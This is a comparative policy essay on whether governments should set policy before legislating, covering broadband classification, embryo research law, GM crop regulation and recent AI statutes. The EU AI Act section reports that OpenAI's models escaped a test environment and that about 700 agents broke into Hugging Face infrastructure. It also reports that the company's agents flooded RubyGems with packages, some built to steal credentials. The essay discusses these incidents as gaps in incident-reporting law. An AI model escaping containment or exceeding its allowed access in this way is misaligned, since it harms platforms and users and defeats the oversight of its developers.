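In 2015 the FCC's Democratic majority reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and used its statutory power to exempt providers from most of the old telephone rules, including price controls. A Republican majority reversed the reclassification in 2017, and a Democratic one restored it in April 2024. Two months later the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit relied on its own reading to hold that broadband is an information service, and set the 2024 rules aside.

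Broadband's official classification changed four times in ten years while Congress left the two definitions alone. This is an odd form of lock-in, because only the wording stayed fixed. In 2018 Congress came close to stepping in when the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the Republican repeal, but the House never voted on it. Each party preferred the chance of winning at the FCC or in court to compromising on a new statute.

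Settling a policy first would not obviously have helped, because in 1996 the parties had no agreed view on net neutrality and hardly anyone had heard of the problem. The difficulty came from attaching a large set of duties to a technical category. In 2018, California instead prohibited internet providers from blocking lawful websites, slowing them down or taking payment to favour them. Providers sued, arguing that federal law barred the state from doing this, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block the California law.

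## Biotechnology: did commissions and policies settle the moral question?

Telephone policy is mostly about money and coverage, and people who lose an argument over licence fees can usually accept the result. Compromise over research on human embryos is harder because some people believe an embryo has the same right to life as a child. Genetically modified (GM) crops have also divided countries for thirty years. Supporters of settling policy first can point to Britain, where a committee spent two years on the embryo question and proposed a limit that has been law since 1990.

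### Sixteen people and one number

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in the womb. The technique also left spare embryos that scientists could study, and no British statute covered either IVF or embryo research. In July 1982 the government set up an inquiry, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend "policies and safeguards" (Hansard, 1984). Warnock later recalled that ministers wanted advice on whether to permit IVF at all.

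Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field sent evidence, and the public sent 695 submissions. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) examined 97 pieces of evidence on embryo research and found no consensus about the embryo's moral status. Many contributors discussed only the science and avoided the ethical question.

The committee's members didn't agree either, so they declined to decide when an embryo becomes a person. According to *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, an encyclopedia entry on their work, they asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. They concluded that it deserved some legal protection, though less than a child or an adult. They recommended letting scientists study embryos under licence for up to fourteen days after fertilisation and making unlicensed use a crime.

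The members accepted that an embryo develops continuously, so no particular day had to matter morally to everyone. They chose fourteen days because the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about that point. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so people who care about individual human beings could accept that there was no individual to protect yet. The nervous system also starts to form only after that. The British Medical Association favoured fourteen days too, while the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested seventeen, when early neural development begins.

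Seven of the committee's sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Three wanted to ban it, and four would have allowed it only on embryos left over from IVF. The committee therefore endorsed creating embryos for research by just nine to seven.

Most members could support the fourteen-day limit, though for different reasons, so it is closer to Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreement than to the ranking of values that supporters of settling policy first want. Even the committee's general approach is open to dispute. In their foreword, the members refused to only weigh costs against benefits, because they thought people first had to ask whether the research was right. Hammond-Browning nevertheless considers their approach utilitarian, which is a fair description of letting scientists use embryos for other people's benefit.

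### Parliament nearly chose the opposite

Opponents of embryo research found support in the committee's words. In November 1984 an MP presented a petition from 258 residents of Margate and nearby towns, who welcomed the committee's view that the embryo's status was "a matter of fundamental principle" and should be set out in legislation (Hansard). Another petition in the same series accepted procedures on an embryo only for that embryo's benefit.

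In February 1985 the House of Commons went against the committee and voted 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have ended research on IVF embryos. Supporters of research used parliamentary procedure to keep the bill from a final vote. Parliament acted quickly on another of the committee's subjects, banning commercial surrogacy agencies that same year.

Doctors and scientists had good reason to show that they could police themselves. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected IVF clinics and approved research within the fourteen-day limit. It had no legal powers and relied on clinics to cooperate. Legislators could watch the limit work for five years before they voted on it.

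The government published a policy paper in 1987, three years after the committee reported. Ministers offered two alternative clauses on embryo research, one banning it and one allowing it under licence. Even a long and careful policy process therefore left the main moral choice to Parliament. In a free vote in April 1990, MPs chose the licensing clause by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November and created a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

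Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the change since 1985 to scientists campaigning together while their religious opponents became divided. Shortly before the vote, doctors also announced the first pregnancies from embryos screened for inherited disease, which gave MPs a concrete benefit to weigh.

In a 2007 debate, Baroness Hooper praised the preparation for the act, which she thought had taken almost ten years, and took the act's survival as proof that the preparation had been valuable. The six years between the report and the act did little harm, partly because of luck. Few laboratories worked on embryos, all of them knew that MPs had nearly banned their research, and the Voluntary Licensing Authority could visit every clinic. A government can't count on these conditions in a field with thousands of companies.

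### Changing the act without moving the line

Parliament has amended the rules on embryos several times but kept the fourteen-day limit. In 2001 it let scientists use embryos to study serious disease, which opened the way for stem cell research. A 2008 act allowed "saviour siblings", children selected as embryos to provide matching tissue for a sick brother or sister, and human-animal hybrid embryos for research. In 2015 Parliament permitted IVF with a third person's mitochondria, to prevent some inherited diseases. The government announced in 2021 that people could store eggs, sperm and embryos for up to 55 years, instead of the usual ten (HFEA).

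The act's definition of an embryo caused more trouble than its limit. The drafters had described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning, demonstrated with Dolly the sheep in the 1990s, doesn't involve fertilisation. In November 2001 a High Court judge accepted an anti-abortion group's argument that the act did not cover cloned human embryos, and Parliament passed an emergency act against reproductive cloning within three weeks. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld that decision in 2003. The judges considered Parliament's purpose in 1990 and concluded that it wanted to regulate all live human embryos made outside the body. The committee's work probably helped them by providing a clear record of that purpose.

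By 2016 researchers had grown human embryos in the laboratory for 13 days, close to the fourteen-day limit (BioNews, *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*). At a conference in 2024 Peter Thompson, chief executive of the regulator, the HFEA, announced its recommendation to extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, proposed a maximum of 30 days, which would let researchers study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Under its proposal, the HFEA would set a time limit for each project as a licence condition.

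The Nuffield Council held a public dialogue, including a citizens' summit of 110 people. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the change was an ethical question for society, not a scientific one, and thought the dialogue had helped to bring the public back into the debate. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, objected that participants had learned about the likely benefits from scientists, who stood to gain most from the change.

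Smajdor also doubts that the fourteen-day rule was ever a moral constraint. When Parliament adopted it, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for more than a few days, so it barely restricted researchers. A rule that forbids something impossible will last a long time even if it settles no moral question, so the rule's survival for its first 25 years is weak evidence that the committee settled anything. Cave writes in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* that the report has stood the test of time. This is truer of the licensing system, which burdened clinics and scientists from the start, than of the fourteen-day rule.

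The broader principle may outlast the number. In *Modernising fertility law*, HFEA staff call for reform but still start from the embryo's special status. They told peers before a June 2026 debate that much of the 1990 act remains fit for purpose but that parts are increasingly out of date (HFEA). The government seems in no hurry to change it. According to HFEA papers from July, Thompson named two bills of interest in that year's legislative programme, one on the health service and one on regulation in general.

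### Germany: a similar commission and a stricter law

West Germany also began with a commission. In 1984 the ministers of justice and research appointed a working group under Ernst Benda, who had just left the Federal Constitutional Court after presiding over the census judgment. The group reported in November 1985, and a majority would have allowed some research on embryos left over from IVF if the research promised medical knowledge of great value.

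Germany's parliament decided otherwise in December 1990, when it passed the Embryo Protection Act about six weeks after the British act became law. The German act makes it a crime to use an embryo for anything that doesn't serve its own preservation. Doctors may fertilise an egg only to start a pregnancy in the woman it came from, so egg donation is illegal. Offenders face up to three years in prison.

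Memories of Nazi medical crimes, the constitution's guarantee of human dignity and pressure from churches and feminist groups all pushed Germany towards a ban on embryo research, though the constitution did not clearly require one. In 1975 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state must protect unborn life at least from the fourteenth day after conception, but left open what the state owed to earlier embryos. Two commissions a year apart were both willing to allow some research, yet the two parliaments passed opposite laws. The outcome depended more on the legislators and their political culture than on the quality of the inquiry.

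The German law also has no equivalent of the HFEA. The federal parliament had no general power over reproductive medicine until a constitutional amendment in 1994, so it relied on its power over criminal law. German doctors with a new technique couldn't ask a regulator for a licence, as British doctors could, and had to guess how a criminal court would rule. In 2006 a Berlin gynaecologist who had tested embryos for genetic defects before transferring them reported himself to prosecutors to find out whether he had broken the law. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that he hadn't. The Bundestag, the lower house, responded in 2011 by banning the tests except for serious inherited disease or a high risk of stillbirth or miscarriage, and by requiring an ethics commission to approve each case.

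German legislators also worked around their own ban without repealing it. Since 2002, scientists have been able to import embryonic stem cells made abroad before a fixed date, originally 1 January 2002. In 2008, after the older cells had become less useful, the Bundestag moved the date to 1 May 2007. German scientists could therefore do research that depended on other countries destroying embryos.

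Later attempts at a full reform have failed. The Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, has called for a new reproductive medicine act. In April 2024 a government commission concluded that parliament could legalise egg donation, but the governing coalition collapsed that November without having changed the law. Germany's ban on embryo research has lasted as long as Britain's opposite policy of licensing it, but Germans don't agree about the ban. How long a law lasts is therefore weak evidence of whether it settled the moral dispute.

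### Europe defines a modified crop

The European Community, later the EU, also had a policy document before it had a law on GM crops. The European Commission set out a framework for regulating biotechnology in 1986 (Wüger, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, 2006), and ministers adopted two directives in 1990. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1990) defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material "has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally". This process-based definition depends on how a plant was made, not on what it is like.

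Anyone who wanted to sell a GM seed had to apply to one country's authority with an assessment of its risks to health and the environment. If that authority was satisfied, the other member states had 60 days to object. If none did, the approval was valid throughout the Community. If one of them objected and the countries couldn't agree, the matter went to the Commission and a committee of national representatives.

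The 1990 directive exempted older techniques with a long safety record. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and kept the useful ones. Those plants fit the definition of a GMO, but the directive did not apply to them.

The European Community stopped approving GM products in October 1998, although no law had changed. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would try to block new approvals until the Community had full rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision to approve nothing more until stricter rules were in place. Applications stalled because governments kept asking for more information, and in some cases an authority refused its final consent to a product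 that had passed every earlier stage. Six countries also kept bans on products that the Community had already approved.

Ministers agreed on a stricter regime at the same 1999 meeting. The environmental news service edie's report *EU* lists a ten-year limit on new approvals, compulsory tracing and room for ethical considerations alongside science. The new directive followed in 2001 and the labelling rules in late 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the Community had operated a "de facto" moratorium and caused "undue delay", according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

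The EU resumed approving GM products in 2004, but its member states still disagreed. Wüger noted that their ministers regularly failed to reach a majority for or against a product, so the Commission had to approve it alone. In 2015 EU legislators, who had in effect given up on a common answer, let each country ban the growing of GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half did.

### A court, a definition and a ten-year repair

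Gene editing exposed the weakness of the process definition. Tools such as CRISPR, which scientists developed in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from another species. A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight other associations challenged in court a French rule that exempted all plants with induced mutations from the GMO requirements. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which explained its reasoning in a press release, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018).

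The judges held that the exception covered only the older techniques. They reasoned that newer ones might carry risks similar to those of adding foreign genes and could produce new varieties much faster, so exempting them would defeat the directive's aim of precaution. This was a defensible reading of the text, but it led to odd results. Suppose one breeder irradiates thousands of wheat seeds and finds a useful mutation, and another makes the same change with CRISPR. The two plants have identical DNA at that point, and the first may carry many other unknown mutations, but only the second needs full GMO approval. No laboratory test could tell the two changes apart, so inspectors would struggle to enforce the distinction.

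According to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, developing a crop under these rules often cost several tens of millions of euros, which mostly limited the market to large multinational companies. This was an awkward outcome for the small farmers who had brought the case.

A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the GMO rules were unsuited to gene-edited plants. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and legislators adopted them on 17 June 2026. *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) puts a plant in category 1 if its changes could also have occurred in nature or through conventional breeding, within limits on their size and number. Once an authority has verified this, most GMO rules no longer apply to the plant. Other gene-edited plants fall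 in category 2 and still need GMO approval. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with remain entirely under the old rules.

The legislators also excluded from category 1 any plant designed to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide. An edit for herbicide tolerance may be no larger or riskier in itself than one for better flavour, but the legislators dislike the kind of farming it encourages. They had argued for decades about the safety of a technique when part of the dispute was about pesticides, and with this exclusion they finally dealt with that part openly.

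The dispute continues. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) includes a complaint that Parliament failed farmers, consumers and breeders. Regnault-Roger and her co-writers regret that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no simpler regulatory route. The new rules will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and plants must meet the 2001 requirements until then. The correction of one definition will therefore take effect ten years after the court's ruling and sixteen years after the technique arrived.

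### The United States writes no new statute

American officials decided they didn't need a law on genetic modification. In 1974 eleven scientists, including the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different species, because the resulting bacteria might be dangerous. About 150 people, most of them researchers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to restart the work with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda, which made agreement much easier.

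The National Institutes of Health turned the plan into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only laboratories that received federal money, though many companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years, but Congress passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, passed its own ordinance in 1977 after residents objected to a new laboratory.

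In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Officials concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate if agencies judged the product rather than the process used to make it. The Department of Agriculture would handle risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) food. Companies got approvals much faster than in Europe, and more than 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton now comes from genetically modified seed.

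The old statutes fitted some products badly. The FDA regulated a fast-growing salmon by treating its inserted DNA as an animal drug, and approved the fish twenty years after the company first approached the agency. The agriculture department's power rested largely on a law about plant pests, so a developer who used a pest bacterium to insert a gene needed clearance, while one who used another method sometimes did not. In 2016 the department told a scientist that his CRISPR-edited mushroom was outside its rules. It rewrote those rules in 2020, and a federal judge struck down the new version in December 2024.

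The framework did not address the concerns of people who wanted to know what they were eating, which officials had treated as unimportant. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and Congress replaced it with a national one in 2016, thirty years after the framework.

### Three African orders

South Africa, Kenya and Uganda adopted policies and statutes on biotechnology in different orders.

| Country | National policy | Statute | Result |
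|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Biotechnology strategy, 2001 | Genetically Modified Organisms Act, 1997 | Farmers grow GM maize, soybeans and cotton |
| Kenya | Biotechnology policy, 2006 | Biosafety Act, 2009 | Cabinet banned GM food imports in 2012 and lifted the ban in 2022, which led to court cases |
| Uganda | Biotechnology and biosafety policy, 2008 | None | Scientists run field trials, but farmers cannot plant the crops |

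South Africa had some experience before its act, because a committee of scientists had advised on genetic experiments since 1979. Under the act, a council of officials from several ministries decides on applications. The 2001 strategy was mainly about building an industry, and did not reopen the question of whether South Africans wanted their staple food to come from GM seed, as most of the country's maize now does.

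Opponents took their case to court. The environmental group Biowatch fought for years to see the records behind the permits, and in 2009 the Constitutional Court overturned an order that Biowatch pay the seed company Monsanto's legal costs. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal set aside the approval of a drought-tolerant maize because officials had not properly considered the risks. South Africa's early statute gave farmers and companies a working system and critics rules they could enforce in court.

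For biotechnology, Kenya followed the order that its Senate committee now recommends for AI, with policy first and then law. The government adopted a policy that favoured biotechnology, and parliament passed an act based on it. The act created a National Biosafety Authority to assess each product. In November 2012 the cabinet banned imports of GM food without taking the Authority's advice. A French team had just published photographs of rats with large tumours and blamed GM maize, and the health minister cited such fears. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban lasted ten years.

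William Ruto's cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, during a severe drought. A lawyer, a farmers' group and others sued, arguing among other things that the government had not consulted the public. Judges dismissed challenges in 2023 and 2024, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal halted imports again until it could hear an appeal. Kenya had a written policy, a matching statute and a specialist regulator, but none of them stopped ministers from reversing course twice. It lacked a rule requiring the cabinet to use the process parliament had created.

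Uganda's policy also supported biotechnology, and scientists there have bred bananas that resist disease or contain more vitamin A. Parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017, but President Yoweri Museveni sent it back. He worried that GM seed would mix with indigenous varieties, and that patents would reward companies and ignore the communities that had developed the original crops. In 2018 Parliament passed a revised bill that would have made those responsible for GM products liable for harm even if they were not at fault. Museveni returned that bill too, and it never became law.

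The 2008 policy did not settle who would own the seeds or who would pay for damage, so the bill failed partly over value choices that the policy could have addressed. Kenya's draft AI policy also leaves liability to later legislation.

### Why the embryo limit held better than the crop rules

The British limit covers only how long a scientist may keep an embryo alive. Warnock's committee left abortion and contraception out of its inquiry, so people could accept the limit without giving up their views on either. The European approval system assessed whether a crop was safe, but many opponents cared more about seed patents, pesticides or the right to avoid GM food. No risk assessment could satisfy a farmer who did not want to depend on a large seed company, so governments that represented such farmers kept objecting.

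The fourteen-day limit is also clear, and an inspector can check compliance from a laboratory's records, whereas nobody can tell by inspecting a grain of wheat whether its mutation occurred naturally. But the limit is counted from fertilisation, and scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that closely resemble early embryos without using an egg or sperm. Because these structures have no day of fertilisation, researchers and the HFEA have had to work out separately how to govern them.

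A permanent regulator helped too. The HFEA has dealt with cases that Parliament never discussed, and in 2016 it licensed a London laboratory to edit the genes of embryos within the fourteen-day limit. Kenya also had a regulator, so creating one is not enough. The British limit is in an act, so neither ministers nor the HFEA can extend it without going back to Parliament.

In 1979 a US Ethics Advisory Board that reported to the federal health department concluded that scientists could ethically study embryos for up to fourteen days. Warnock's committee reached the same limit five years later. The government let the board lapse in 1980, but federal rules still required its approval for any IVF research grant, so the funding stopped for more than a decade without a vote. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year. Private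 laboratories face no federal time limit, only guidelines that scientists wrote for themselves.

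## AI laws passed so far: the order countries took

Colorado, the EU, Japan and South Korea have passed general AI statutes. Canada's bill died in parliament, South Africa withdrew a draft policy, and the United Kingdom has relied on published principles and older laws. The first of the general statutes date from 2024, and their most important duties have not yet taken effect, so their results are harder to judge than those of Europe's rules on GM crops, which are more than thirty years old.

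### The European Union prepares for five years

The EU spent the longest on its policy. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and in April 2019 they published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and fairness. The experts called all seven equally important, which doesn't help a drafter decide how to treat a diagnostic system that is very accurate but impossible to explain.

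The experts also avoided saying what Europe should forbid. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that governments should never permit. He later complained in a newspaper that the group had dropped the term under pressure from industry. The published guidelines instead list tracking people, AI that passes for human, scoring citizens, and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns".

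Legislators later treated the experts' four concerns differently in the EU AI Act. They banned social scoring, banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and allowed chatbots as long as people know they are dealing with a machine. They left out weapons because the act doesn't cover military systems. The experts had picked the right topics, but legislators decided how to handle each one by bargaining over clauses.

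The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 settled more. It proposed binding duties only for high-risk uses of AI, and about 1,200 people and organisations responded. The Commission kept this approach in its bill of April 2021, and the approach survived three years of negotiation. Supporters of settling policy first have no better example from AI. But the white paper left open one of the most divisive questions. A draft leaked in January 2020 had raised the option of banning facial recognition in public places for up to five years, while the final version only called for a debate.

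### A chapter nobody had planned

The European Commission's 2021 bill attached most duties to a system's intended purpose, so a tool for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter wasn't. A large language model has no single purpose, so when OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, legislators had to decide what to do about the models behind such products. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's text.

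That raised the question of whether the makers of these models or the firms that build on them should pay for making them safe, and the EU had no policy on it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on models. France and Germany had model developers of their own to protect. The Parliament wanted duties, and the two sides compromised that December. Under the compromise, every provider must document its models, and providers of the most capable ones, which pose "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers and report serious incidents. Supporters of legislating first can fairly cite this as a case where a bill forced governments to settle a policy, because they took positions only when the bill was in front of them and a European election was six months away.

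The hurry left a mistake in the act's definition of a serious incident. The definition covers incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it when they added the chapter on models.

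In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roughly 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Nobody died, and Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under EU law. The only reporting category that might fit is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

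The Commission had already tried to close the gap without new legislation. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording, but neither binds companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the definition of a serious incident may be part of the reason.

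A longer policy process might not have prevented this problem with the definition, because most of it is a drafting slip that a careful reader could have caught quickly. The reporting duty has a clear enough purpose, which is to let the AI Office hear about dangers before they spread, and LawAI wants officials and judges to interpret the definition in light of that purpose. But legislators did leave a policy question open, which is whether companies must report a near miss that harmed nobody.

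### The prepared part of the act is late

The chapter on models has applied since August 2025, on schedule. The duties for high-risk systems, which officials had been preparing since 2020, were due to start in August 2026 but did not.

In May 2023 the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to write the technical standards for these duties. According to the European Parliament, they missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard was out, on quality management. Some member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites both delays as reasons for postponing the duties. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products such as lifts have until 2 August 2028. The postponement took effect six days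 before the original compliance deadline.

The Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Legislators also used the occasion to narrow the definition of a safety component, so that fewer products count as high-risk, and to soften the duty to train staff in using AI. They banned AI systems that undress real people in pictures, with effect from December 2026, after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains.

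The EU loosened its AI act in some places and tightened it in others within two years of passing it, far faster than it fixed its definition of a modified crop. The act's central choices were harder to change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she considers the duties on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. Legislators who disagree with her about the duties could still accept that description, since almost all the duties remain in place.

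Ojanen and colleagues note that the EU had presented its rules as "future-proof", and they thought this claim was already weakening when the Commission proposed the changes in late 2025. Their expert panel had expected implementation to matter more than the text, and missing standards and offices are failures of implementation. But part of the delay may come from a question of values, since the act left standards bodies to define "acceptable" risk.

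### Colorado replaces an act it never used

Colorado's legislators passed their AI act in May 2024, before the state had an agreed policy on AI in business. The act required "reasonable care" against discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It borrowed many of its terms from the EU act, which the EU had not yet officially published, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* (2024).

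Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI act "with reservations". He told legislators that laws against discrimination usually prohibit discriminatory conduct, whereas this one governed "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He doubted that companies should be held responsible for unintended discrimination, as when a bank's model turns down more applicants from one ethnic group although nobody at the bank meant it to. He urged the legislature to revisit the point before the act took effect.

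That took two years. Within weeks, Colorado's governor, its attorney general and the act's sponsor in the state senate wrote in a public letter that they were open to delaying it (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). Attempts to amend the act in 2025 failed (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026)). Legislators only moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Then xAI sued to block the act, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the case (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

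Meanwhile the governor had convened a task force, which spent about six months writing a policy framework. According to the Colorado House Democrats, the replacement bill contained many of the task force's recommendations. Senators introduced the bill on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It passed the senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the first act, also sponsored its replacement. Colorado therefore wrote its policy framework after passing its first law and before passing its second.

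Under the new act, an employer that rejects an applicant using a scoring tool must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can have wrong data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Employers no longer have a duty under the act to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), though older laws still prohibit discrimination. The new act requires courts to divide liability between the tool's maker and its user according to their fault. This clearly answers the question Polis raised, but consumer groups dislike it.

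Law-first and policy-first advocates can both cite Colorado. Law-first advocates can argue that the state appointed a task force only because it had first passed an act that alarmed people. Policy-first advocates can argue that a task force in 2023 would have saved two years. They have a point about the time, because the first act was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so no rejected applicant benefited from it.

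Colorado is poor evidence for lock-in, since legislators undid their original AI act almost unanimously. But they did so before any company or court had relied on it, and the pressure for change came from businesses with lobbyists and lawyers, which the rejected job applicants of 2024 didn't have. The outdated American rule on old emails has lasted forty years partly because the people it harms are just as unorganised.

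The argument now concerns the attorney general's rules, which will clarify what companies must disclose after an adverse decision. The rules were still in draft in late October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 start date. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked for another twelve months (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), while EPIC and two other groups urged the state to strengthen the rules.

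### Canada's bill without a subject

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and those that failed could have faced penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of their worldwide revenue. But the bill left the government to define "high-impact" later by regulation, so members of parliament were considering these penalties without knowing which companies might face them.

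Academics and rights groups objected to this gap. They also complained that the ministry had not consulted the public before introducing the bill, and that the official enforcing the act would answer to the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The ministry responded in 2023 with a document explaining its plans, and said it expected the regulations to take about two years after the bill passed. That autumn the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, offered to add a list of high-impact uses to the bill, including hiring and health care. A committee was still working through the bill in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request and all unfinished bills lapsed.

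Canada's bill let legislators avoid deciding what duties to impose, and the minister supplied the missing content only after more than a year of criticism. With a bill like this, a country neither debates its aims nor votes on duties. Kenya's bill has the same fault to a lesser degree.

The next government did not bring the act back. In June 2026 it introduced a narrower bill that would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) quotes no figures or definitions from the bill, but reports that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada thinks its effectiveness depends heavily on how officials work out the details. Critics had said much the same about the earlier act in 2022.

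### Japan and South Korea order a policy by statute

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act sets up a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister and orders the government to write a national plan for AI. Under the act, companies should cooperate with the government's measures, but it contains no fines. Officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved.

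Japan's cabinet adopted the plan in December 2025, seven months after the vote. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. That aim at least gives officials a reason to favor growth when it conflicts with caution, guidance that the EU's seven equally ranked requirements did not provide. Japan's ordinary civil law still determines who compensates people for harm.

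Requiring a national policy by statute addresses one weakness of the policy-first approach, which is that a ministry may never finish the policy. It doesn't make the policy agreed or stable. Japan's act requires a plan but leaves its contents to the cabinet in office, so a later cabinet can write a different plan and still comply.

South Korea's act combines a similar duty with rules for companies. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes out of 264, twelve days after impeaching the president. The consensus in a divided parliament looks like what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, because members who wanted to promote the industry and those who wanted to restrain it could both vote for the act.

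South Korea's act has been in force since 22 January 2026. The science minister must write a national plan every three years. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems. Companies with the largest models, defined by a threshold the government set by decree, have extra safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It is not yet known how the rules will work when companies resist them.

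A definition in the Korean act includes an easily missed decision about who bears the burden. Korean rights groups complained that the duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer services built on it, while an employer that screens applicants with a purchased tool counts as a user and owes them nothing under the act. The Korean government had published ethics standards in 2020, but a drafter can't determine from a general commitment to human dignity whether the employer should have duties.

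### South Africa withdraws its draft

South Africa began with the policy, as it had with telecommunications. Its communications department published a draft for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft had six pillars, including job creation and human-centred deployment, and proposed a commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson. The government withdrew it on 26 April. At least a tenth of its academic references were fictitious, which suggested that its writers had used an AI tool without checking the output, although the draft itself called for "vigilant human oversight" of AI (DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)).

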